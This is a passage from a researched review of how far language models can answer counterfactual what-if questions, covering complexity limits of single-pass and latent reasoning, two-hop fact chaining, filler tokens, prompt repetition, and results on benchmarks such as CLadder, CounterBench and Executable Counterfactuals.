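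In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal numbers back into the network, or runs some of its layers again, instead of writing a token. If the number of repetitions is fixed, the result is a deeper network of fixed depth, and the same limit applies. The limit also applies to a model that has learned to skip its chain of thought and answer at once. If the number of repetitions grows with the input, however, latent reasoning can take fewer steps than written reasoning. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) considers calculations drawn as a graph in which each node depends on earlier nodes. Written reasoning can evaluate the graph one node at a time, so the number of steps is proportional to the graph's size. Latent reasoning can evaluate all the nodes at one level together, so the number of repetitions is proportional to the graph's depth,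 although the model may have to be much larger. For the cups, about log n repetitions are enough, because the model can combine the shuffles in pairs.

The ceiling also applies to any scaffold that runs the model a fixed number of times, whatever information is carried from one run to the next. For example, a scaffold that collects three one-word answers and takes a vote is still under the ceiling. A scaffold can get past it on a serial task only if the number of passes grows with the size of the problem.

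### Running a causal model forwards

A structural causal model without feedback loops is a graph of the kind that Xu and Sato analyse. Predicting an outcome means evaluating the causal model's equations in order. In the sprinkler example, the longest path has three arrows: the season affects the sprinkler or the rain, which wets the pavement, which makes it slippery. If a question states the equations and background values, a pass with a few dozen layers has ample depth for this example and for most what-if questions in which a change acts through a few mechanisms.

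The cup example shows what can go wrong with longer chains. Leaving out the second shuffle is an intervention. The starting row is known, so there is nothing to infer, and running the remaining shuffles gives E A C D B instead of A D C E B. The other shuffles stay in place, so predicting the new final row is about as hard as predicting the original one. If a transformer of fixed depth could do this for sequences of any length, TC0 would equal NC1.

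A long chain of mechanisms is a problem for a single pass when the mechanisms don't combine in a simple way, and length alone doesn't make it one. Suppose each of a thousand lamps in a line either copies the lamp before it or does the opposite. If somebody switches on the first lamp, the state of the last depends only on whether the number of "opposite" lamps is odd, so counting them is enough to work it out.

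Even checking whether a change could affect an outcome can be a serial problem. An intervention on X can affect Y only if a path of arrows leads from X to Y. Checking for such a path in a large diagram is the route problem from the table above, which transformers can't solve in general without written steps if the usual conjectures hold. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a number of written steps proportional to n² is enough.

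### Abduction as a search

A counterfactual also requires abduction, the step that infers hidden background factors from what happened. *Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2024) treats it as the key step and calls the other two steps straightforward. *MultiVerse* (2019), a paper on a programming system for causal inference, considers abduction the hardest part and finds exact solutions usually difficult or intractable.

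Abduction isn't always hard. In the short program described earlier, the hidden number r could only be a whole number from 2 to 8. One can test all seven candidates in parallel, so if the program is shallow, finding r needs little more depth than running it. In the cups example, someone who knows the shuffles and the final row can also recover the starting row by undoing the shuffles in reverse order.

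The trouble starts when there are many hidden factors and their effects can't be undone one by one. Suppose a machine has three hidden switches, and its light is on only if all of these conditions hold:

- switch 1 or switch 2 is up;
- switch 1 is down or switch 3 is up;
- switch 2 or switch 3 is down.

Predicting the light from the positions of the switches is easy, since one can check all the conditions at once and see whether any fails. This computation is in AC0, the smallest of the classes above. Now suppose the light is on and the switches are hidden. Only two of the eight possible settings remain: either switches 1 and 3 are up, or only switch 2 is. In both cases, the light would have been off if switch 3 had been in the opposite position. If switch 1 had been down, the light would have been off in the first case but on in the second, where switch 1 was already down, so we can't tell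 from the observation which would have happened.

Thirty switches have more than a billion possible settings. Deciding whether any setting satisfies a given list of conditions is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Checking a proposed setting is quick, but no known method finds one in polynomial time in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Abduction for general programs includes this problem, because a program can output 1 exactly when its hidden inputs satisfy the conditions. A transformer with a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P, so it could always find an explanation only if P equals NP. Unlike the limit on the cups, this one doesn't come from the number of layers. A solver called by a scaffold faces the same worst case, even if it is much faster and more reliable on the cases it can handle.

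Answering a counterfactual may also require considering more than one explanation. To give a definite answer, one has to establish that all the remaining settings lead to the same answer, and to give a probability, one has to add up their weights. Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning has an advantage here, because choosing tokens at random lets a model estimate some totals that are intractable to calculate exactly.

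*On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) seems to contradict all this. It proves that counterfactual questions are no harder than questions about association or intervention if the causal model is fully specified. The proof uses a standard method that joins two copies of the model, one for what happened and one for the imagined case, with shared background factors. The difficulty of exact calculation depends largely on treewidth, a measure of how tangled the graph is. The joined graph's treewidth is at most one more than twice the original's, so counterfactuals are tractable if the other two kinds of question are.

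The two findings are compatible because a question about association can already involve reasoning from effects to hidden causes. Answering "The light is on, so how likely is it that switch 1 is up?" requires a search through the same settings. The hard part is working backwards from the light to the switches, and imagining a switch in another position adds little difficulty. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) finds that difficulty rises from one level of Pearl's hierarchy to the next in a different task, deciding whether any causal model could make a given set of statements true. Even in that task, the difference disappears for the most general kinds of statement.

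Abduction remains easy when treewidth is low. If each condition on the light involved only two neighbouring switches in a row of thirty, one could go along the row and note which positions of each switch are still possible given the conditions so far. That takes about thirty short written steps, even though there are more than a billion possible settings.

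## Do models answer what-if questions inside a single pass?

In principle, a model can answer a counterfactual question in a single pass if the causal chain is short and the hidden factors are easy to infer. Small networks trained to do this succeed without writing anything down. The evidence for the large models behind chatbots is less direct, because most experiments test only whether a model can work out one intermediate result and use it without writing it down.

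### Inferring and copying the noise

*Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) studies a linear regression task in which the right answer depends on hidden noise in the factual case. In a simple version, every observation in the prompt follows the equation y = βx + u, where the slope β is the same for all observations but isn't given in the prompt, and each observation has its own noise u. The model must predict what y would have been for one of these observations if x had been different.

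Suppose y = 2x + u, where u is noise, and an observation has x = 3 and y = 7. What would y have been with x = 5? Abduction gives u = 7 − 2 × 3 = 1. The intervention sets x to 5, and the prediction is 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. If the noise averages zero, a network that skips abduction will answer 10, the best guess for a new observation with x = 5.

The size of the errors therefore shows which question a network is answering. A network that has the slope exactly right but ignores the noise is off by u every time, so its average squared error equals the variance of the noise. Copying y from another observation with x close to 5 roughly doubles that error, because the other observation has its own noise. A network can get close to zero error only by using the y of the observation in question.

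According to the conference version of *Counterfactual reasoning*, transformers can do this by inferring a "latent concept" (the slope in the example above) and carrying over the noise from the factual observation. Performance depended on self-attention, network depth and the diversity of the training data. Diversity plausibly matters because a network trained on only a few slopes can memorise them, while one trained on very many has to work out the slope from the prompt.

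The same paper shows that for a broad class of functions, a counterfactual can be computed by transforming the observations in the prompt. In the example, the transformation is y′ = y + β(x′ − x), where x′ is the new input and y′ the new output, and it gives 7 + 2 × 2 = 11. The noise cancels out, so a network could answer correctly without computing u. Correct answers alone therefore can't show whether a network follows Pearl's three steps or applies this transformation directly.

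A similar doubt applies to the slope. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, point out that an ideal predictor would infer the hidden coefficients of such a task, but that transformers might use heuristics and statistical shortcuts instead.

The conference version of *Counterfactual reasoning* reports two pieces of evidence from inside the networks. First, the latent concept is linearly represented in the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. A fixed weighted sum of those numbers therefore recovers the concept. This shows that the information is present but doesn't by itself show that the network uses it. Second, the paper identifies "noise abduction heads" among the attention heads, the units that select which earlier tokens to gather information from,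 and describes them as central to the counterfactual computation.

These heads do more than copy a word. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) examined how language models complete a sentence when the prompt contains a false statement. A few heads promoted the false word by attending to it and copying it. Two others strongly favoured the true answer, though they also attended mainly to the false word. Because the false word was already in the prompt, a model could give the "counterfactual" completion without inferring anything. In the regression task, by contrast, the value of u is not in the prompt, and a network can recover its effect only by combining an observation with the slope.

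### From regression to deployed models

The regression study shows that ordinary training can teach a transformer to do abduction without written steps. The theory of what transformers can express does not guarantee that training will achieve this. The study also undermines the claim that predicting the next item in a sequence can never produce counterfactual inference.

This result is much weaker evidence about chatbots. A program that generates synthetic data can compute the factual and counterfactual outcomes from the same noise, so it can supply any number of correct answers. Ordinary text contains few such pairs, because nobody observes what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. The task also has a fixed form, while someone who asks a chatbot why a shipment was late doesn't specify which equation to fit.

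The abduction is also easy, because one observation and the slope determine the noise exactly. In the earlier example of the three hidden switches, the observation does not always determine a single correct answer, so success at regression is not evidence that a network can search through rival explanations.

*Counterfactual reasoning* extends the result to stochastic differential equations, which describe quantities that change over time under random shocks. The researchers regard this as preliminary evidence that transformers could write counterfactual stories. That is a long step from numerical sequences, because the hidden factors in a story are not just shocks of a known type but include characters' motives and events the narrator never mentioned.

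### Why chaining facts matters

Experiments on large models mostly use *multi-hop* questions, which require a chain of facts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) defines them by treating each relation as a function. If r₀ maps a song to its performer and r₁ maps a person to their spouse, then the spouse of song e₀'s performer is r₁(r₀(e₀)). The performer is the *bridge entity*, which the question does not name.

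Many what-if questions contain such a chain. For example, to work out whether a shop would have had bread this morning if the coast road had been closed, a model needs to know which bakery supplies the shop and which road the bakery's van takes. A model that knows both facts but cannot combine them will get the answer wrong for reasons unrelated to counterfactuals.

But a model can chain facts without doing counterfactual inference. The question "Which road does the van of the shop's supplier take?" uses the same two facts, but it doesn't suppose that anything was different or require inferring hidden circumstances. If the van broke down this morning and the shop had bread anyway, the shop must have had another source, such as loaves left over from yesterday, so it would probably have had bread with the road closed too. That answer depends on an observation about this morning, which the chain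 of facts from shop to road doesn't include.

So if a model can't answer two-hop questions in one pass, it will also fail many what-if questions, but success on two-hop questions doesn't show that it can do abduction. Even a correct two-hop answer may not involve two steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* notes that it is still unclear whether models break such questions into single hops internally or store the combined relation directly. A model trained on many texts saying that Yoko Ono was married to the singer of *Imagine* can name her without first identifying John Lennon.

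### Combining facts learned separately

To rule out memorised answers, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models invented facts. They created 693 sets of three names, each with a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. For 450 sets, the training data included the two separate facts and the two-hop question of where the person's spouse was born, answered both with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. They then tested the models on the two-hop question for those 243 sets.

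The researchers fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. The models answered the single-fact questions correctly. They also did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but their accuracy was at chance when they couldn't.

The order in which the network stores the facts probably does not explain the failure. Information moves up through the layers during a pass, so the network has to look up the spouse in a lower layer than the birthplace. If the storage order were random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. The researchers also forced the right order by training the spouse facts into layers 0 to 12 and the birthplace facts into layers 12 to 24. This did not help, and neither did an extra training signal that rewarded the network for representing the spouse internally.

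Yet the same models could combine two invented facts without writing out any steps if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person named Kevin has Python as his favourite programming language, a model often correctly named the creator of Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues conclude that language models can definitely reason in two hops without writing out the intermediate step. They warn that artificial experiments can make this ability look weaker than it is, and that memorisation can make it look stronger.

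In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled everything their models read by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group of people, the training text also included two-hop statements, such as when someone's friend was born, while for the rest it contained only single facts.

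With no two-hop statements in training, the models answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly and almost no two-hop questions. The researchers then tried nine formats for the additional text. The best format raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for people in the first group who were left out of the later question-and-answer training. No format raised it above 2% for the second group. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone. The models had apparently learned to combine facts about particular people rather than learning a general method.

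Training texts that always named the bridge entity did not help when used alone. Texts that left it out, which more closely resemble the test questions, worked much better. This suggests that training a network on written-out reasoning does not automatically teach it to do the same reasoning without writing it out.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see a person in multi-hop contexts during pretraining before it can reason about that person in this way. The Kevin result seems to conflict with this, since Kevin is an invented character. The two findings may be compatible if the model needs to have seen the bridge, rather than the person, in such contexts. Python appears in many texts that link it to other things, whereas the second group's friends and enemies never served as bridges in the training text. Neither study tests this explanation directly, and the largest model Karmim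 and colleagues trained had only 774 million parameters.

A model is therefore much more likely to answer a what-if question in one pass when the question states the facts it needs. If the question says that the bakery supplies the shop and that its van takes the coast road, the model has a good chance of combining the two facts. If it has to recall them from separate documents, it may fail to combine them even when it knows both.

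### Extra tokens with nothing in them

In earlier tests, Lanham and colleagues found that commercial models gained nothing from filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, but more recent models do gain from them. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with public weights, on four kinds of task in *Reading Between the Dots*.

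| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add another to it | 54%, 72% | – |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Give the last letter of a name that must first be recalled | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet all helped about equally, while scrambled sequences did worse. Filler before the question did nothing.

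The equations come closest to a what-if question. In one item, the model is given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, among other things, and has to find 3da − 79, which means computing 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. If someone changed the first line to ab = 40, the same steps would give 98, and the model would have predicted the result of an intervention. So DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task, 31% without filler and 61% with it, gives a rough idea of how reliably a large model can run a short causal model forwards without writing out the steps. The item includes every value that matters, so the model never has to infer a hidden one.

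Brauer and colleagues also examined the dots with the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to the values in its earlier layers to see which token they would produce. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two recalled numbers, the first number was readable at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the answer was correct, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it was wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

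To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers took pairs of questions that differed only in the fact to recall. They copied the network's stored values at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of likely tokens, and the model output it 13% of the time. The dots therefore influence the answer, but the question evidently also affects it by other routes.

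On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with filler as without it, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where it was written. These findings agree with the theoretical result that filler adds width, not depth. The improvement does not conflict with that result, because a few steps of arithmetic fit within the layers of a large network.

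Commercial models show similar gains. Brauer and colleagues cite tests by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which counting to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to only 34%.

Such figures are best read as upper limits on what a single pass achieves, because a closed model may have reasoned out of sight. Hidden reasoning is less likely in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, because their developers did not use reinforcement learning to train them to write chains of thought. The related Kimi K2.5 does have such training, and Brauer and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section before its answer. Filler still raised its accuracy on the equations from 31% to 46%.

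### Repeating the question

If a prompt describes a situation and then proposes a change, the network processes the description without any information about the change. Repeating the whole prompt avoids this, because every token in the second copy can draw on the complete first copy.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested the effect of giving the prompt twice. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to answer without reasoning. At a lenient threshold (p < 0.1), repetition produced a statistically significant improvement in 47 of 70 tests and a significant loss in none. The largest gains came on tasks that the researchers had designed to benefit from repetition. When asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two.

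Repeating only part of the prompt may not be enough. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated just the question on three reading and general-knowledge datasets and found it made no difference.

Leviathan and colleagues also padded the prompt with periods to the same length, and this did not help. DeepSeek V3 was among their models, so the result seems to contradict the gains from dots. But the two studies used different benchmarks and different prompts. Leviathan and colleagues told the model that the periods were irrelevant and to ignore them, while Brauer and colleagues gave it five worked examples that contained filler. Until somebody varies these differences one at a time, it is unclear which of them made dots useful.

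None of the benchmarks in the repetition study includes counterfactual questions. Repetition would probably still help with what-if questions that put the change last, because the network can process the facts in the second copy after reading the change in the first. In the study, the advantage largely disappeared when models reasoned in writing. Repetition then improved results in five tests, worsened them in one and made no significant difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to restate the question when they start to reason.

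## How well do models reason about what-if problems in one written response?

A model that writes out its reasoning doesn't have to fit all three steps of a counterfactual into one pass. If the prompt also states the causal rules, the model only has to apply them, not recall them. The best models now answer more than 90% of questions correctly on CLadder, one of the most widely used tests of this kind, though shortcuts in the questions probably account for part of that score. Models from 2025 did much worse on problems that hide a value.

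### CLadder and its shortcuts

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, contains about 10,000 yes-or-no questions from all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each question starts from a causal diagram with probabilities. A causal engine computes the correct answer, and a template turns the problem into English. The prompt contains everything the model needs, so *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes CLadder as a measure of "execution accuracy".

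*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) quotes the original overall scores as 52.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.0% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Later models trained to reason in writing did far better. *CRAwDAD* (2025) cites an earlier test on 100 of the questions, in which DeepSeek-R1, o1 and o3-mini scored between 89% and 92%.

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions and tested models up to GPT-5.6 Sol. They also trained a random forest, a simple classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. Its only inputs were surface features of each question, such as its length, a few of its numbers and whether it contained words like "increase". The last column of the table covers deterministic counterfactuals, whose rules involve no chance.

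| | All questions | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87% | 49% |
| GPT-4 (2023 version) | 71% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5, without written reasoning | 81% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5, with written reasoning | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without written reasoning | 84% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with written reasoning | 94% | 93% |

The random forest does so well because the wording and the numbers often reveal the answer. Many questions about interventions give how often X occurs without Y and how often it occurs with Y, then ask whether setting Y from outside would make X more likely. Comparing the two numbers is nearly always enough to answer correctly. But this comparison isn't causal reasoning, and it would give the wrong answer about the drug that looked good only in the hospital records. In the questions on collider bias (a correlation that appears only because of how the cases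 were selected), the answer depends only on whether the question uses "affect" or "not affect".

Language models may use such shortcuts too. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the causal diagram and background conditions from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, which made the answers impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one case, removing "hard" from "hard-working" took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong. The researchers conclude that the models most likely learned the patterns of CLadder's question generator from copies of the questions in their training data.

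This is convincing for the overall scores, but less so for the deterministic counterfactuals. The random forest did no better than chance on those, so the surface features it used don't explain GPT-5.5's 94%. Memorised patterns would presumably help GPT-5.5 whether or not it wrote out its reasoning, but writing it out raised accuracy by 24 points. Most likely, GPT-5.5 used the extra steps to work through the rules. The small effect of deleting the diagram is also weaker evidence than it looks, because these questions used ordinary variable names, and a model can often guess from those what affects what.

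### Invented words and a checking step

*CounterBench*, by Chen, Singh and colleagues, which appeared at the 2026 AAAI conference, prevents that kind of guessing by giving events invented names, such as "Kelp" and "Ziklo". Each of its 1,200 yes-or-no questions involves five to nine events, and half of the correct answers are "yes". The basic questions change one event. Others change two events at once, build one supposition on another, add an observation, or include a confounder.

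In one template, X causes V1, which causes V2. V1 and V2 jointly cause V3, which causes V4. V4 and X jointly cause V5, which causes Y. The question is whether Y would happen if neither X nor V3 did. The answer is no, because without V3 there is no V4, without V4 no V5, and without V5 no Y.

With an ordinary prompt, most of the models that they tested scored about 50%. The researchers also tried CausalCoT, a prompt from the CLadder project that tells the model to extract the diagram, classify the question and write it in formal notation before solving it. They then developed their own method, CoIn, which divides the work into five phases:

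1. Extract the causal links and the stated values.
2. Infer the background conditions from the observed facts.
3. Replace the rules for the changed events with fixed values.
4. Work out the consequences, always choosing an event whose causes are already known.
5. Go back over every event, recalculate it and look for contradictions.

| | Ordinary prompt | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 49% | 59% |
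| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 76% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68% | 71% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52% | 74% | 92% |

Chen and colleagues describe the gains from CausalCoT as minimal for most models, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 gained more than 20 points. Of the remaining errors with CausalCoT, 86% came from working out the consequences and 12% from misreading the causal links. CoIn targets errors in working out the consequences, and in tests of two Gemini 1.5 models it also raised accuracy on CLadder's counterfactual questions from about 64% with an ordinary prompt to 79%. These comparisons test the method as a whole, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the final check and how much from taking the events in a sensible order.

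Newer models do surprisingly badly on CounterBench. Clarke and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on it, asking for one-word answers. Even with reasoning switched on, the models scored 50% and 52%. The researchers take this as evidence that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to other tests.

Still, GPT-5.5 can probably follow a chain of nine events, since GPT-4o gets 89% with the right instructions. The wording may be part of the problem. The expected answers are correct only if V1 wouldn't occur without X, but "X causes V1" doesn't imply this, since something else might cause V1. CoIn removes this ambiguity by instructing the model to treat each causal statement as an equation. In the original tests, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories, which could mean that it consistently misread the rules or that it wasn't reasoning at all. Neither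 study tests which explanation is right.

CounterBench also has shortcuts. The random forest, which relied on surface features, scored 79% on it, higher than any language model scored with an ordinary prompt or CausalCoT. A score in the seventies is therefore not good evidence of causal reasoning.

### Questions with a hidden value

Vashishtha and colleagues criticize many counterfactual tests, including CounterBench, for leaving nothing hidden to infer. In CounterBench's "observation" questions, for instance, the template states that a starting event occurred, so the model can work forwards from that fact.

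Another of their examples is a test of a model's arithmetic in an unfamiliar number base. In base 10, 27 + 62 = 89, but in base 9, 27 + 62 = 100. Its designers called the base-9 version counterfactual. In Pearl's terms, though, it is a question about an intervention, because solving it only requires applying a different rule to known numbers.

*Executable Counterfactuals*, published in October 2025, avoids this by hiding a random value, as in the short program described at the start. The hidden value, r, is a whole number from 2 to 8. The program computes r − x if x is 15 or less. For larger x, it computes x + r if r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. Suppose it then divides the result by 3 and returns the remainder, which is always 0, 1 or 2. A run with x = 16 returned 2. What could the output have been with x = 10?

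| r | Output with x = 16 | Fits the observed 2? | Output with x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 → 0 | no | −8 → 1 |
| 3 | 19 → 1 | no | −7 → 2 |
| 4 | 20 → 2 | yes | −6 → 0 |
| 5 | 80 → 2 | yes | −5 → 1 |
| 6 | 96 → 0 | no | −4 → 2 |
| 7 | 112 → 1 | no | −3 → 0 |
| 8 | 128 → 2 | yes | −2 → 1 |

The observation leaves 4, 5 and 8 as possible values of r, so with x = 10 the output would have been 0 or 1. Ignoring the observation and running the program with a fresh r could give 0, 1 or 2. The abduction therefore affects the final answer here only by ruling out 2.

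The researchers score answers in two ways. Exact match requires the complete set of possible outputs and nothing else. F1 gives partial credit by combining the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that the model found. Under the usual definition of F1, a model that assumed r = 4 and answered only "0" would score 0.67, and a model that skipped abduction and answered "0, 1, 2" would score 0.8. Because F1 can be this high when a model skips abduction, there is a good reason to look at exact match instead.

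Vashishtha and colleagues report that the accuracy of models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 falls by 25–40% when questions conceal the hidden value instead of revealing it. The table gives the share of exact matches when the value is concealed.

| Type of program | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs with if-else branches | 76% | 61% | 26% |
| Longer programs with nested branches | 90% | 59% | 33% |
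| Three hidden values | 42% | 59% | 42% |
| Programs with while loops | 74% | 47% | 4% |

Every model was instructed to think step by step and not to run the code, so each answer is a single written response. According to the paper, reasoning models are nearly perfect when the question reveals the hidden value but "achieve less than half" when it doesn't. For o4-mini, this is true only of the programs with three hidden values. It got 90% of the longer branching programs right, so hiding the value can't have lowered its accuracy much there.

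Loops show most clearly why a hidden value makes a problem harder. One of the printed programs keeps two totals, both starting at zero, and runs x rounds, numbered from 0. In each round, it adds the hidden value r and the round number to the first total, and twice the round number to the second. If the first total is then larger than the second, it subtracts 5 from the first. At the end it adds the two totals, divides by 5 and drops any fraction. The task is to work out what the output would have been with x = 8, given that it was 36 with x = 10.

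The only whole number that fits is r = 9, and the answer is 23. If the question included r, a model would only have to simulate eight rounds. To find r, it has to simulate ten rounds for each candidate value, or set up an equation and still check when the subtraction applies. Models without special training in reasoning mostly scored below 10% on these problems, but could exceed 70% when the question included r. So some of that gap comes from the longer calculation rather than from not knowing the method.

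Another possible cause of the low scores with three hidden values is that the printed example gives one output and three unknown inputs without the range the inputs come from. So a model has no clear point to stop looking for more solutions, and exact match gives no credit for an incomplete list. On these programs, o4-mini did hardly better than GPT-4o, though it beat GPT-4o easily on all the others.

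Models have the same difficulty with word problems. In one from the same study, catering trays cost $68 each, with 14% off that price and an unknown service fee added per tray. The total for six trays is $353.88, and the question is what eleven would have cost. Six trays come to $350.88 after the discount, so the fees add up to $3, or 50 cents a tray, and eleven trays would have cost $648.78. GPT-4o got 93% of such problems right when the fee was given and 69% when it wasn't. Llama 3.3 70B got 95% and 82%.

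All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Clarke and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CLadder and CounterBench but not on these programs, so the gap in the table may not hold for 2026 models.

### How the reasoning goes wrong

Reading the models' written reasoning, Vashishtha and colleagues found three typical failures:

- *Listing every possibility.* The model tries r = 0, r = 1, r = 2 and so on, and simulates the program each time.
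- *Assuming a value.* In one response, the model settles on r = 3 because the problem would otherwise be too complex.
- *Needless case distinctions.* The model divides the problem into cases and subcases, and goes round in circles.

Assuming a value is a failure of abduction because it ignores the observation, but listing every possibility is not. The table for the remainder example lists all seven candidates, which is a good way to find r. Listing becomes impractical only if each trial takes many steps or the range is large.

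The researchers had o4-mini rate the written reasoning from 1 to 5 on planning (whether it worked backwards to the hidden value r and then forwards to the answer) and separately on execution (whether the calculations were right). Larger Qwen2.5 models got better ratings for execution but not for planning, and the 7-billion-parameter model planned better than the 32-billion-parameter one on three of the four types of program. The researchers conclude that size alone doesn't improve abduction. But they instructed o4-mini to give the lowest planning score to reasoning that begins by listing values of r without using the observed output to narrow them down. Some of the low ratings may therefore reflect an inelegant method that would still reach the right answer.

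*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study at the machine learning conference ICLR, divides what-if reasoning differently, into four tasks. A model must identify the relevant variables, draw the causal diagram, find what the question changes, and infer the outcome. The researchers built these tasks from 11 existing datasets of text, images, mathematics and code. For each task, they supplied the correct results of the earlier ones so that an early mistake couldn't affect later scores.

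Once models had the variables, they drew the diagram well, with F1 scores mostly above 90%, and they were generally good at finding the change. They had more trouble with the final outcome and with mediators, the variables between the cause and the outcome. GPT-5's F1 on the outcome ranged from 88% on everyday what-if questions to 69% on a dataset about generating code, and Llama 4 Scout's ranged from 64% to 39%. In CounterBench's error analysis, models also read the causal links correctly but then failed to work out the consequences.

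The four tasks leave out abduction, however. In the study's example, a student from a low-income family has no tutor, studies five hours a week and scores 78. With a tutor, the student would have studied nine hours and scored 85. The study's formula calculates the 85 from the tutoring, the new study time and the family's income, without using the original score of 78. By the standard of Vashishtha and colleagues, this is a question about an intervention. The 11 datasets also include the number-base test that they criticise.

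A causal diagram also doesn't contain the rules. It shows that tutoring affects study time, but not that tutoring raises study time from five hours to nine. In one problem that Yang and colleagues discuss, a marathon runner collapses, and the expected mediator is dehydration. One prompting method led models to answer "overexertion" or "lack of training" instead. The researchers attribute this to overthinking, but nothing in the sentence about the runner rules these answers out. The study is therefore better evidence of where models depart from an expected explanation than of whether they can apply stated rules. Instructions to reason step by step raised the outcome scores by only 2 to 5 points, perhaps because several of the models already reasoned in writing by default.

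This problem is greater for open-ended questions, because they have no single correct answer. For *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 such questions, on topics from physics to history, and had GPT-5.4 judge models' explanations. Half of the score depends on whether the response itself supports each causal link, and half on whether it meets a list of requirements for the question. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6%, though the judge was a model from the same developer. Because the score measures the quality of an explanation, it can't be compared with accuracy on the programs.

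### Training models to do it

Vashishtha and colleagues also used their generated programs to compare two ways of training small Qwen2.5 models. Both methods trained only on the short branching programs. In the first, the small model learned to imitate reasoning written by a larger one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the small model wrote its own attempts and received a reward only when its final set of answers was exactly right.

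The table shows exact matches for the version with 7 billion parameters.

| Type of program | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short branches, as in training | 14% | 59% | 68% |
| Longer branches | 28% | 42% | 58% |
| Three hidden values | 18% | 23% | 36% |
| While loops | 3% | 2% | 8% |

The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to every new type of program and to the word problems, though the training contained only code. Imitation helped a great deal on programs like those in training but failed on loops and word problems. On harder programs, the models trained by imitation returned to the three failures described above. Imitation did improve all three sizes of model on programs with three hidden values, so the paper's statement that it mostly hurt performance on new kinds of problem is too strong for those programs.

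How far reinforcement learning generalised depends on the comparison. The trained 7-billion-parameter model roughly matched an untrained model ten times its size on the two hardest types and far surpassed it on the others. But it still got only 8% on loops, while the larger model that supplied the reasoning for imitation got 63%. According to the ratings, the trained models usually had the right plan for these problems but made mistakes in the calculation. A model allowed to run the code would avoid many of those mistakes. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse on the training type after reinforcement learning than after imitation, scoring 20% rather than 44%. It may have found too few correct answers on its own to learn from.

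The programs all came from a few templates, which limits what a model can learn from them. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) instead had language models write the causal programs, adding one variable at a time. This worked better than writing a whole program at once. For example, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in translating a clinical scale for stroke severity into a program in 52 of 100 attempts when it worked step by step, and in 20 of 100 when it wrote the program in one go. The training questions ask for all the relevant variables, so a model gets no credit for a lucky guess about the outcome alone. Astorga and colleagues report that training on programs with meaningless variables also improved answers to medical questions and to problems in ordinary language.

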